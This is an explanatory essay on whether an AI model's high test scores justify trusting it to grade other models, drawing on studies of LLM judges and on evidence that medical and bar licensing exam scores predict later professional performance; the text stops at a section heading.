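# When test scores justify trusting an AI model to evaluate other models

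## The argument from a high score to the authority to grade

An AI judge is an AI model that grades, ranks or corrects the output of another AI model, called the candidate. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge" because most judges are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM judges as an alternative to evaluation by human experts.

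A judge receives the task, the candidate's output, grading instructions and sometimes a correct answer for comparison, and returns a verdict. The instructions can be short. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces one version of those used by *Arena-Hard*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that ranks chat models. In this version, the judge reads two answers to the same request, considers whether each is helpful, relevant and concise, and picks one of five labels, which range from "Assistant A is significantly better" to the same verdict for B, with a tie in the middle.

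AI judges have spread because human graders are slow and expensive. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) needed about 15,000 ratings from paid participants to establish how positive or toxic 1,200 sentences were. An AI judge can pick the best of sixteen answers to a question for about eight US cents, at the prices given in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026). *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. AI judges appeared in under 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, by which time human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking an AI judge against people.

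### The jobs of a judge

Scoring benchmark answers is the simplest judging task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had ten models grade Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, on 600 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. Each judge saw the questions, the official answers and Gemini's answers, and marked Gemini's answers correct or incorrect. Ranking models means adding up many such marks, or many preferences like those in *Arena-Hard*.

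Verdicts can also steer training. In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), a small judge model reads a chest X-ray report, an exam question, the official answer and two lines of reasoning. It picks the better line of reasoning, and the training procedure turns these choices into a score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists a related example, the large commercial Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, whose developers report using a model to supply rewards on tasks whose results are hard to verify. When a judge's verdicts are used in training, the candidate drifts towards whatever the judge rewards, including mistakes.

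Developers also use judges before release to estimate how often a new model fails its tasks or breaks a safety policy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, note in *Balanced Accuracy* that these estimates feed directly into release decisions. Other judges check a single piece of reasoning step by step for defects before anyone relies on it.

Correcting errors is the most ambitious job, and the same skill applies to human-written work. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of several hundred very hard math problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set, and in June Epoch AI replaced it with *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of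 the problems.

### Choosing judges by their scores

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do Before You Judge* that researchers commonly choose AI judges by how well the models answer questions themselves, or by their rank on a leaderboard, assuming that a model that answers well will also judge well. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) found much the same assumption in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* when they examined the most cited work on AI judges, where impressive general performance counts as a reason to expect a capable evaluator.

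Some recent projects use test scores to shortlist models, then check how well those models grade. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, first used a preliminary judge to grade answers to a sample of 300 questions. It then compared the grading of the three highest-scoring models (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) with human assessments, and chose the two that agreed best with people as judges. This is much more careful than simply picking the top scorer, though it still excludes any model that grades well but has a middling test score.

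Subramanian offers perhaps the best evidence for trusting high-scoring models to grade. The study tested fourteen "decision models", which answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about a text without writing prose, as judges. It drew some of them from a general leaderboard. Scores on two such leaderboards closely predicted judging accuracy, even though neither leaderboard contains judging tasks. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none, was 0.96 across twelve models on one leaderboard and 0.95 across nine on the other. Leaving out one family of models lowered the figures to 0.89 and 0.78.

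That is encouraging for drawing up a shortlist. It is also a favourable case, because a decision model picks from fixed options both on the leaderboard and when it judges, whereas a chat model earns most of its exam scores by producing answers. Subramanian points out that neither leaderboard measures whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, or how well the model resists attempts to sway it.

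*CultureConverse* (2026), a paper on culturally informed assistance in East and Southeast Asia, chose its judge by comparing eleven candidates directly with the consensus of human raters. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, came closest, scoring within one point of the consensus 90.1% of the time. A ranking of general ability would not have shown that it was the best match.

### Six premises

Relying on a model's verdicts because of its high test score requires six premises. The inference is natural because someone who cannot follow a proof cannot grade it, and a model that tops the mathematics tests can evidently follow many proofs.

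1. The score measures a real ability. This fails if the model had memorised the test, so that its score collapses on fresh questions of the same difficulty.
2. That ability carries over to real work. Evidence against it would be high scorers who do the job no better than low scorers.
3. Ability to do the work brings ability to judge it. If models that solve more problems are no better at marking other models' solutions, the premise is false.
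4. The judging holds for the candidates at hand, including ones stronger than the judge. A judge whose error rates climb when a new candidate arrives would refute this.
5. The judge does not share the candidates' errors or favour them. It fails if the judge passes the mistakes it would have made itself, or marks its own relatives' work above its merit.
6. The judge's accuracy suffices for the decision. This is false wherever the wrong verdicts cost more than the use can bear.

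The argument needs all six premises. If one is false, the model might still be a good judge, but its score doesn't justify trusting it. Anyone who has directly tested the model's grading on the candidates in question can do without the first three premises, whatever the model scored on exams. Those three matter because people often haven't run that test.

Professions also rely on these premises. They treat passing an exam as evidence of competence at work, and competence at work as evidence of fitness to supervise others, so their record is a useful guide to the first half of the argument. For models, the link between doing a task and judging it is already in some doubt, because Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two abilities once they compared them question by question.

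In medicine, trust in an AI judge can depend on several of these premises at once. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 43 used judges with no medical specialisation, so they relied on general ability carrying over to clinical text. In 27 of the 49, the only judges were OpenAI's GPT models. The review warns that when a GPT model also wrote the text being judged, writer and judge would have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the judge would give high marks to errors that neither recognised.

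### Terms for testing the premises

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, whether or not they are correct. Validity is how well the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. A judge that always prefers the first answer is perfectly reliable but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compared 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments, found a similar problem in two judges in commercial use. Their repeat verdicts agreed almost perfectly (above 0.95), but the order of the answers severely biased them.

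Agreement between judges can be misread in the same way. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of people and two other models, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and reaches 1 when two raters always agree. GPT-5 scored 0.82 and 0.83 with the other models and 0.68 with the people. The paper cites both results as support for its judge. The agreement with people is respectable, but the higher figures may partly reflect habits the models share, and they are weak evidence that the verdicts were right.

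Validity also depends on the use, so a judge validated for one task may not be valid for another. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of questions for people who design AI judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often treat a judge as validated because an earlier study found it sound on a different task.

A criterion is the later outcome that a test is supposed to predict. For a medical exam, it might be patient deaths or supervisors' ratings. For a judge that reviews code, it might be how often the code it approved later breaks. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts that outcome.

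A gold label is the verdict that evaluators treat as correct, whether it comes from an answer key, a proof checker or expert review. Gold labels can be wrong, as the errors in *FrontierMath* show. They can also depend on the judges they are meant to check. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that their ten judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. But for 553 of the 600 questions, the gold label was the judges' own majority verdict, which was used wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed. The set-ups were unanimous on 429 questions, so none of them could be marked wrong on those. The judges could see the official answer, so they were probably right in nearly all of those cases, but the 96.5% partly measures their agreement and doesn't show how well they would grade without an answer key.

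A judge can pass a wrong output, which is a false accept, or fail a correct one, which is a false reject. Two judges can make the same number of errors, with one making mostly false accepts and the other mostly false rejects. In the same study, switching the judge model changed the share of errors that were false accepts by up to 56.1 percentage points, though accuracy stayed high on average. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where judges looked for defective steps in chains of reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it reported a defect but missed many real ones, which for a reviewer are false accepts.

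### One judge, 84% and 98% accurate

Judging accuracy is the share of a candidate's outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the gold label. It depends on the candidate as well as the judge. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones, and it marks 1,000 answers from each of two candidates.

| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 950 |
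| Wrong answers | 400 | 50 |
| False accepts (40% of wrong answers) | 160 | 20 |
| Answers accepted | 760 | 970 |
| Score the judge reports | 76% | 97% |
| Correct verdicts | 840 | 980 |
| Judging accuracy | 84% | 98% |

The judge is the same in both columns. It is 14 points more accurate on the stronger candidate because that candidate gave fewer wrong answers for it to miss. Accepting every answer unread would be 60% accurate on the weaker candidate and 95% accurate on the stronger one, so the judge's 98% is only three points better than no judging at all. If the judge were used to catch errors before release, it would let through 20 of the stronger candidate's 50 errors.

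The general relation is short. Let *θ* be the true share of right answers, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

reported score = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

judging accuracy = *sθ* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *θ*)

With *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.4, the reported score is 0.4 + 0.6*θ* and the accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4*θ*, so both rise with the quality of the candidate. The candidates' true scores differ by 35 points, but their reported scores differ by only 21, because the gap is multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is 0.6. This quantity is called Youden's J. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by it or by an equivalent measure on a more familiar scale, the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. That average is 80% for both candidates here.

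Collot and colleagues also describe a case in which the more accurate judge was the worse choice. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. One was 90% accurate but missed 36 violations, while the other was 85% accurate and missed 20. The first judge was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses, which is a real merit, but a safety team is likely to care more about missed violations.

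Lin and colleagues found the inflation on real tests with eleven judges, all 2025 models or older, marking answers from weaker models. On grade-school arithmetic problems, which candidates mostly get right, the share of answers the judges accepted was 1 to 7 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. On *MMLU-Pro*, a harder test that spans many subjects, the gap was 11 to 22 points. Harder questions may also have made the judges less accurate, so the larger number of wrong answers may not explain the whole difference.

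False rejects pull the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates any candidate whose true score is below 75% and understates any candidate above that. They also show how to undo the distortion, by solving the first formula for the true score:

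*θ* = (reported score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the weaker candidate in the table, this gives (0.76 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.6, the correct value. But the calculation requires knowing *s* and *f*, which takes human labels. In one case, it took about 200 labels to narrow the true score to a range of ten points.

Like the table, the correction also assumes that the judge treats both candidates' mistakes alike. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models that answered *MMLU-Pro* questions. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, and the second figure was too close to zero to distinguish from guessing. The gap was much smaller in mathematics. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could give a confident result in favour of the less accurate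 model.

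## What medical licensing exams forecast about later practice

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on whether test performance carries over to real work, because doctors sit standardised exams and hospitals record what happens to the patients they treat years later.

### Minimum competence

A licensing exam tests for minimum competence, the least knowledge and skill with which someone can safely practise. Passing implies little about the rest of a person's career, as American bar examiners have explained. In a 2009 column in The Bar Examiner, Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, answered a complaint that nobody had studied whether bar exam scores predict success as a lawyer. Case wrote that the exam shows whether candidates can apply their knowledge to the problems in front of them at the time, and isn't meant to predict anything. Prediction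 is the purpose of admissions tests such as the LSAT, which can soon be checked against first-year law school grades.

Case thought it unreasonable to expect a licensing exam to predict how well lawyers practise, for several reasons. No standard measure of good lawyering works across every kind of practice. Income and awards are easy to count but irrelevant, and ratings require unbiased raters who are all equally strict. People who fail the exam never practise, so nobody can find out whether they would have done badly. Disappointing results would also be hard to interpret, because the pass mark might be at fault rather than the questions. And a lawyer who knows the law can still let clients down through disorganisation, alcohol abuse or dishonesty.

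Michael Kane, the organisation's departing director of research, supplied the theory behind this position in the same issue of The Bar Examiner (2009). Kane argues that validating a use of test scores means defending a chain of inferences. In a medical exam, the first inference is from the candidate's performance to a score, for which Kane wants a reliability above 0.8, and preferably above 0.9, across graders and sets of questions. The next is from the score to practice, on the ground that the questions sample what doctors need to know and do. The last is to a decision to license or refuse, which assumes that the pass mark is set sensibly. One weak inference undermines the decision, however strong the others are, so Kane advises examiners to claim no more than the decision requires.

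Kane claims only that the competence that exams measure is necessary for good practice but not sufficient. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but one who does may still be ineffective. Kane declines to claim that candidates with higher scores will perform better in practice than those with lower scores. Anyone who picks the top-scoring model as a judge is making that stronger claim. The examiners' reasoning supports ruling out models that fail a relevant test, but not ranking those that pass.

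*A Case for Valid and Nondiscriminatory Bar Exams* (2020), a law journal article, credits bar examiners with making scores more reliable but faults them for doing less to match the exam to the competencies lawyers need today. *Building a Better Bar* adds that there has never been an agreed, evidence-based definition of minimum competence, and without one, nobody can know whether the exam measures it.

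The critics have a point, because the examiners' position depends on a prediction. Case says that lawyers who lack competence would put the public at risk, which implies that people below the pass mark would do worse work than people above it. If scores were unrelated to later work, turning away low scorers would not protect the public.

### Deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals

Medical examiners have been more willing to look for a link between exam scores and later practice. To practise in the United States, doctors must pass the three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues reported that, among doctors who had trained abroad before working in America, those with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates among their patients about a decade later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a 2018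 study mainly about misconduct, calls such evidence a "holy grail" for examiners and describes the 2014 paper as the only study of its kind.

Norcini and other colleagues then linked USMLE scores to nearly 200,000 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania, managed by more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists, and again found that higher scores went with fewer deaths. In USMLE's *New Study* (2023), the exam programme presented the result as further support for the exam's role in licensing. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) is a recorded critique of the paper, nearly 45 minutes long.

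Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania records to separate differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their data covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals from 2017 to 2019. Each patient had one of five common, serious conditions: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive lung disease. They adjusted for patients' age, race, other illnesses and number of hospital visits, and for several facts about the doctor and the hospital.

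When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, their patients' odds of dying in hospital were 0.94 times as high (an odds ratio of 0.94). If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of doctors score within one standard deviation of the average. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In these data 2.66% of patients died, and multiplying their odds by 0.94 lowers that to about 2.5%, or roughly 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.89 to 0.99, corresponds to about 0.3 to 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000.

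Other factors mattered much more than the exam score. Physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying and hospitals for about 12%. The exam score and the patient's diagnosis together explained about 1%, and adding the patient's age, other illnesses and similar facts raised this to 14%. By the study's figures, a physician scoring one standard deviation higher on the exam lowered the odds of death about as much as the patient being a little over a year younger.

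One of the adjustments complicates ranking doctors by score. At equal scores, patients of foreign-trained doctors had an odds ratio for death of 0.83 compared with patients of US graduates, a difference as large as that associated with three standard deviations on the exam. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review by Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), found that foreign graduates tend to score lower on large licensing exams. Whatever explains the lower death rate, a hospital that hired strictly by score could have turned away the doctors whose patients more often survived.

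Most of the paper's authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which maintains the USMLE data. They declare no conflicts of interest, but an exam's maker has an obvious interest in finding that higher scores are linked to fewer patient deaths. The data are not available for others to reanalyse. These concerns don't justify dismissing the result, which is modest and comes with a frank list of limitations.

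### Screening, prescribing and peer review

*Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2002) followed doctors for longer and looked at everyday care. It tracked 912 family physicians in Quebec, who saw 3.4 million patients during their first four to seven years of practice. All had passed the province's family medicine exam between 1990 and 1993. For each extra standard deviation on that exam, doctors' mammography screening rates were higher by 16.8 per 1,000 people per year. The figure for the national exam at the end of medical school was almost the same, at 17.4. Doctors who scored higher on drug knowledge in the national exam were also less likely to prescribe drugs that could harm the patient, though this result was only just significant (relative risk 0.88 per standard deviation, confidence interval 0.77 to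 1.00). These relationships lasted throughout the follow-up.

A knowledgeable doctor should find it easy to get mammography and prescribing right, so a knowledge exam has a good chance of predicting performance on them. It is harder to establish whether the exam predicts the overall quality of a doctor's work. In *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care* (Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues, 2009), peer examiners in Ontario reviewed the charts of 208 randomly selected doctors who had been in practice for seven to ten years, interviewed them, and judged 15 to be giving unacceptable care. Doctors in the bottom quarter on the national knowledge exam had 3.41 times the odds of this verdict, but the estimate is imprecise because so few doctors failed (confidence interval 1.14 to 10.22). A separate clinical skills exam also predicted the verdicts, but added no significant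 information to the knowledge exam.

An odds ratio above three is weaker grounds for distrusting a low scorer than it sounds. With 15 failures among 208 doctors, and ignoring the study's adjustments for age, sex, training and specialty, it implies that about 15% of the bottom quarter gave unacceptable care, against about 5% of everyone else. Around 85% of the low scorers therefore gave acceptable care, and about half of the doctors who gave unacceptable care had scored above the bottom quarter.

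American internists take recertification exams later in their careers, and the link between their scores and the care they give can look larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a 2013 review, describes a study by Eric Holmboe and colleagues that compared doctors in the top and bottom quarters on the exam. Patients of the top quarter were 17% more likely to receive all three recommended diabetes checks, and women were 14% more likely to be referred for a mammogram. NBPAS's *Association Between Maintenance of Certification Examination Scores and Quality of Care*, a commentary from a rival certifying body, gives the differences as 5.0 percentage points for diabetes and 6.2 for mammograms. The commentary also suggests that high scorers may simply run better-organised offices, where nurses and assistants make sure tests are done.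 High scores did not guarantee good care either. According to the review, even doctors who scored above 600 met all three diabetes measures only 40% of the time.

*Predicting medical graduates' clinical performance using national competency examination results in Indonesia* (Utomo, Randita and colleagues, 2022) found no correlation between new doctors' overall ratings at work and their scores on either the written or the practical part of the national exam. Over three weeks, 31 senior doctors watched 209 new ones at work and rated them on 25 items covering communication, professionalism and patient safety. The ratings may have been too generous to reveal a relationship. At least half of the new doctors received full marks for professionalism, which left little variation for the exam to predict. The new doctors were also interns, whose supervisors can prevent the mistakes that would have set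 a weak doctor apart.

### Exam scores and supervisors' ratings

A licensing exam could be a mediocre predictor of later practice and still be the best one available. In American residency programmes, where new doctors train after medical school, supervisors rate trainees on a standard set of skills known as milestones. One might expect these ratings to predict later practice better than a written exam does, because the supervisors have watched the trainees treat real patients.

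Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared doctors' scores on the internal medicine certification exam, taken soon after residency, with how their patients later fared. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, who specialise in treating hospital patients, and 455,120 hospitalisations of people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted to hospital.

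The ratings were much worse predictors. Patients of doctors rated highly for overall competence were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference well within the range of chance. The interval runs from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so a small benefit is still possible. High ratings for overall competence or medical knowledge didn't predict any of the other outcomes either.

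In absolute terms, high exam scores were associated with about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in the first week, when 3.5% of all patients died. By thirty days the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%, but 8.8% of patients had died, so the absolute difference was still about 3 per 1,000. The high scorers' advantage therefore seems to have arisen in the first week. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the exam, claimed "a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). That phrase overstates a difference of 3 in 1,000. The same study found no relation between exam scores and length of stay or readmission within thirty days.

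Supervisors' ratings predicted later practice better in some other studies. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, a 2024 study of surgeons, reports that milestone ratings predicted early patient outcomes. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, a 2025 paper, found that doctors with better ratings for professionalism and communication later received better reviews from patients. The 2025 paper also cites work in general surgery that found no link between ratings and complications, so the evidence on surgeons is mixed.

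Exams and supervisors' ratings seem to measure different things. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a 2023 review, found that licensing scores in family medicine predicted results on later exams but did not correlate with supervisors' milestone ratings. The licensing exam would therefore look useless if it were validated only against supervisors' opinions, and excellent if it were validated only against other exams. Patient deaths are a better criterion than either, and by that measure the exam falls somewhere between useless and excellent.

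### The people who failed

No study of this kind can compare how passing and failing candidates perform in practice, because those who fail don't practise. Kane calls this difference in performance the most crucial evidence about a licensing exam. When researchers observe only people from a narrow band of scores, the correlation between scores and later performance also looks weaker than it would among everyone who took the test, an effect known as range restriction.

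Suppose exam scores correlate at 0.20 with the quality of licensed doctors' work, and the standard deviation of scores is twice as large among all applicants. If the standard deviation of quality among licensed doctors is 1, scores account for 0.20² = 0.04 of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and everything else accounts for the other 0.96. Among all applicants, scores account for twice the standard deviation in quality, 0.40, which is a variance of 0.16. If everything else still contributes 0.96, the total variance is 1.12, because independent variances add. The standard deviation of quality is then √1.12, or about 1.06, and the correlation is 0.40 / 1.06, or about 0.38.

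The standard correction does this in one step. If *r* is the correlation among the people observed and *u* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those observed, then

corrected correlation = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

This is a large change, as the share of variation that scores account for (the squared correlation) rises from 4% to 14%. However, the formula assumes that the relation between scores and quality continues in the same straight line below the pass mark, where there can be no data. The correction overstates the correlation if doctors just below the mark would have done about as well as those just above it, and understates it if quality drops sharply below the mark.

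Abulela and colleagues argue that, because of range restriction, their result probably understates the exam's true association with performance. They are right about the direction, but the size of the understatement depends on how many people the exam keeps out. Archer and colleagues report that nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes. If the spread of scores among all applicants is only 10% greater than among licensed doctors, a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.22 after correction. An exam that excludes very few people leaves little range restriction to correct for and also gives the public little protection.

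AI judges are easier to study than doctors because a researcher can have a low-scoring model grade a thousand old answers without harming anyone, whereas a hospital can't let unlicensed doctors treat patients to see how they perform. But if all the answers in a judge's test are of similar quality, that narrow range also weakens correlations.

### Better hospitals, better scores

Doctors with high scores might have healthier patients because of where they work. Archer and colleagues note that people who do well on the USMLE get better jobs at better institutions, which probably affect patients' survival at least as much as the individual doctor does. Scores could then correlate with survival even if the doctors' knowledge made no difference. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both of the things being compared.

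The Pennsylvania analysis partly addresses this by allowing each hospital its own death rate and adjusting for the number of patients each hospital treats. But it still partly compares doctors at different hospitals, and its data didn't include staffing levels, specialist availability, or whether a hospital was a teaching hospital. Gray and colleagues used hospital fixed effects, a stricter method that compares doctors only with others at the same hospital. Hospital-wide differences in equipment or nursing can't explain the remaining differences between doctors, though sicker patients might still end up with particular doctors.

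The association persisted within hospitals, which is the best evidence that exam scores reflect something about the doctor. But it may be weaker there than in the Pennsylvania study. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about two and a half standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. At the Pennsylvania rate, that gap would mean about 14% lower odds of death, compared with the 8.0% reduction that Gray and colleagues found within hospitals. The two studies used different exams, patients and time windows, and their margins of error overlap, so the difference is only weak evidence that the choice of hospital accounts for part of the Pennsylvania result.

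Even an unconfounded link between exam scores and patient outcomes wouldn't show that introducing an exam improves care. Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, commissioned the review by Archer and colleagues while it was planning a national exam of its own. The reviewers searched for research published between 2005 and 2015 and found a great deal of argument, but only 24 papers with evidence on whether licensing exams are valid. Some showed that doctors with better scores had better patient outcomes or fewer complaints, and the reviewers accept that better doctors may well get better scores. But none showed that care improves when a country introduces an exam, because none compared outcomes before and after or used a country without an exam as a control.

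### A small effect, for many doctors or for one

Small effects can matter a lot to a licensing board. If the Pennsylvania association were entirely causal, and every doctor in the study had scored one standard deviation higher, about 230 of the 4,021 patients who died would have survived. A written exam costs little compared with that benefit. A board that raises its standards slightly also doesn't need to know which doctors will improve.

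The same figures are of very little use for judging any one doctor. The average physician in the study treated 87 of the patients over three years, of whom 2 or 3 would be expected to die. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the exam changes that expected number by about 0.13 deaths, which is far too little to notice amid chance variation.

The score also doesn't help much in choosing between two doctors. In the Pennsylvania model, patients' odds of dying still differed between doctors after adjustment, and these differences were about seven times as large as the difference associated with one standard deviation on the exam. If they follow a bell curve, and two doctors' scores are one standard deviation apart, the higher scorer has the lower underlying death rate about 54% of the time. For a typical doctor from the top quarter and one from the bottom quarter, the figure is about 60%.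 Some of the variation between doctors must come from differences in their patients that the study couldn't measure, so scores may be a somewhat better guide to skill than these figures suggest, but the higher scorer would still often be the worse doctor.

Choosing an AI judge is more like choosing a doctor than running a licensing board. A board admits thousands of people, so its mistakes about individuals partly cancel out. But a developer may use a single model to grade every answer from every candidate, and if the test score overstates the judge's ability, the error affects all its verdicts.

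## What exam scores miss: everyday skill and conduct

Hospitals keep records of deaths and readmissions, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how well lawyers serve their clients. To find out what a bar exam predicts, researchers have to ask people who have seen the lawyers at work or look up which lawyers later got into trouble.

### New lawyers in Nevada

*Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) compared new lawyers' bar exam scores with ratings from people who had worked with them. According to UC Law SF (2025), the project began after the law school's dean, David Faigman, attacked California's high pass mark in a newspaper and Richard Trachok, of the Nevada Board of Bar Examiners, defended the exam. The two decided to collect evidence together, so the result is harder to dismiss as the work of one side.

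The study combined three sets of data. The State Bar of Nevada supplied first-attempt exam scores for 1,414 lawyers who took the exam between 2014 and early 2020 and joined the state's bar. A survey of those lawyers drew 524 usable replies. Each participant named two supervisors, two peers and one courtroom judge, and the researchers asked them to rate the lawyer from 1 to 5 on 26 skills. Most participants also rated themselves on five of the skills.

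Nevada's exam had a multiple-choice test, essays on legal subjects (one of them ethics) and a performance test, in which candidates use a file of documents to write something a practising lawyer might produce. The table gives the change in ratings associated with one extra standard deviation on each part, as a percentage of the top rating of 5. These figures adjust for age, gender, race and time since the exam. The last column gives the largest share of the variation in any group's ratings that the score alone explained.

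| First-attempt score | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Courtroom judges | Variation explained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 1%* | 0% | 2%* | 4%* | 12% |
| Multiple choice | 2%* | 0% | 2%* | 3% | 10% |
| Essays | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3%* | 2% |
| Performance test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Ethics essay | 0% | −1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

\* statistically significant

The strongest correlation between each score and any group's ratings was about 0.35 for the whole exam, 0.32 for the multiple-choice test and 0.14 for the essays. These are the square roots of the values in the last column.

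Scott and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these effects are too small to matter in practice. They make one exception, for courtroom judges, who gave higher ratings to lawyers with better essays. These judges read lawyers' filings and hear their arguments, so they may see more of what an essay tests than a colleague does. But the exception is weak, because the estimate is very uncertain and essay scores alone explained at most 2% of the variation in any group's ratings.

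The paper also describes an experiment in which a researcher named Foster gave a simulated multiple-choice bar exam to sixteen practising attorneys, all identified as "super lawyers". None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got fewer questions right. The sample was small and the attorneys had nothing at stake, but it seems that lawyers can do well for years without much of what the exam made them memorise.

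### How far to trust the ratings

The percentages make the effects look smaller than they are because they are calculated from the full five-point scale, while nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5. The 4% rise in courtroom judges' ratings is 0.2 points, which is a tenth of that range. Scott and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range but still consider the effects small.

The raters were probably too kind, since the lawyers chose them. No peer gave a rating below 2.5, and outside raters scored the lawyers higher on average than the lawyers scored themselves. Also, 890 of the 1,414 lawyers ignored the survey, and some of them may have been struggling. If weak lawyers with low scores stayed out, the study would understate the relationship between scores and skill.

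Raters also disagreed with one another. Supervisors', peers' and courtroom judges' ratings of the same lawyers were only modestly correlated, and random disagreement hides part of any real relationship. If *r* is the correlation between scores and ratings, and *q* is the reliability of the ratings, then

correlation without rating noise = *r* / √*q*

Suppose two supervisors' ratings of the same lawyers correlate at 0.4, so one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.4. To correct an observed correlation of 0.20 between exam scores and ratings, we divide it by the square root of 0.4, about 0.63. The correlation rises to about 0.32, and the share of variation that scores account for rises from 4% to 10%. This correction removes only random error, so if supervisors mistake confidence for skill, the corrected correlation is a better estimate of how well the exam predicts confidence rather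 than skill.

In Nevada, raters who scored a lawyer highly on one group of skills tended to score the same lawyer highly on all the others, and statistically the 26 ratings behaved like a single rating. Scott and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales measure one underlying quality, effectiveness. It could equally be a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a lawyer influences every rating. In that case the study can't show which skills the exam predicts, because the raters didn't tell the skills apart.

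The study partly avoids the range restriction that affects research on licensed doctors, because it used first-attempt scores and 84 of the participants had failed the first time. About half of those 84 received average or better ratings, which UC Law SF presents as striking evidence against the exam. But supervisors rated lawyers who passed the first time 0.25 points (5%) higher, a statistically significant difference. Everyone in the study eventually passed, many presumably after more preparation, so it doesn't cover people who never passed.

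Faigman and Trachok concluded in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) that the profession had been mistaken to rely on the exam as its only measure of minimum competence. Nevada will replace its exam in February 2027 with a test of basic legal knowledge, a performance test and 60 hours of supervised practice. The study justifies doubting that a higher scorer is a better lawyer. It is much weaker evidence that the exam admits the wrong people, and it doesn't show that the new system will choose better. Supervised practice depends on supervisors' opinions, and in medicine, supervisors' opinions of newly trained hospital doctors were poor predictors of deaths among the doctors' patients.

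### Tests that resemble the work

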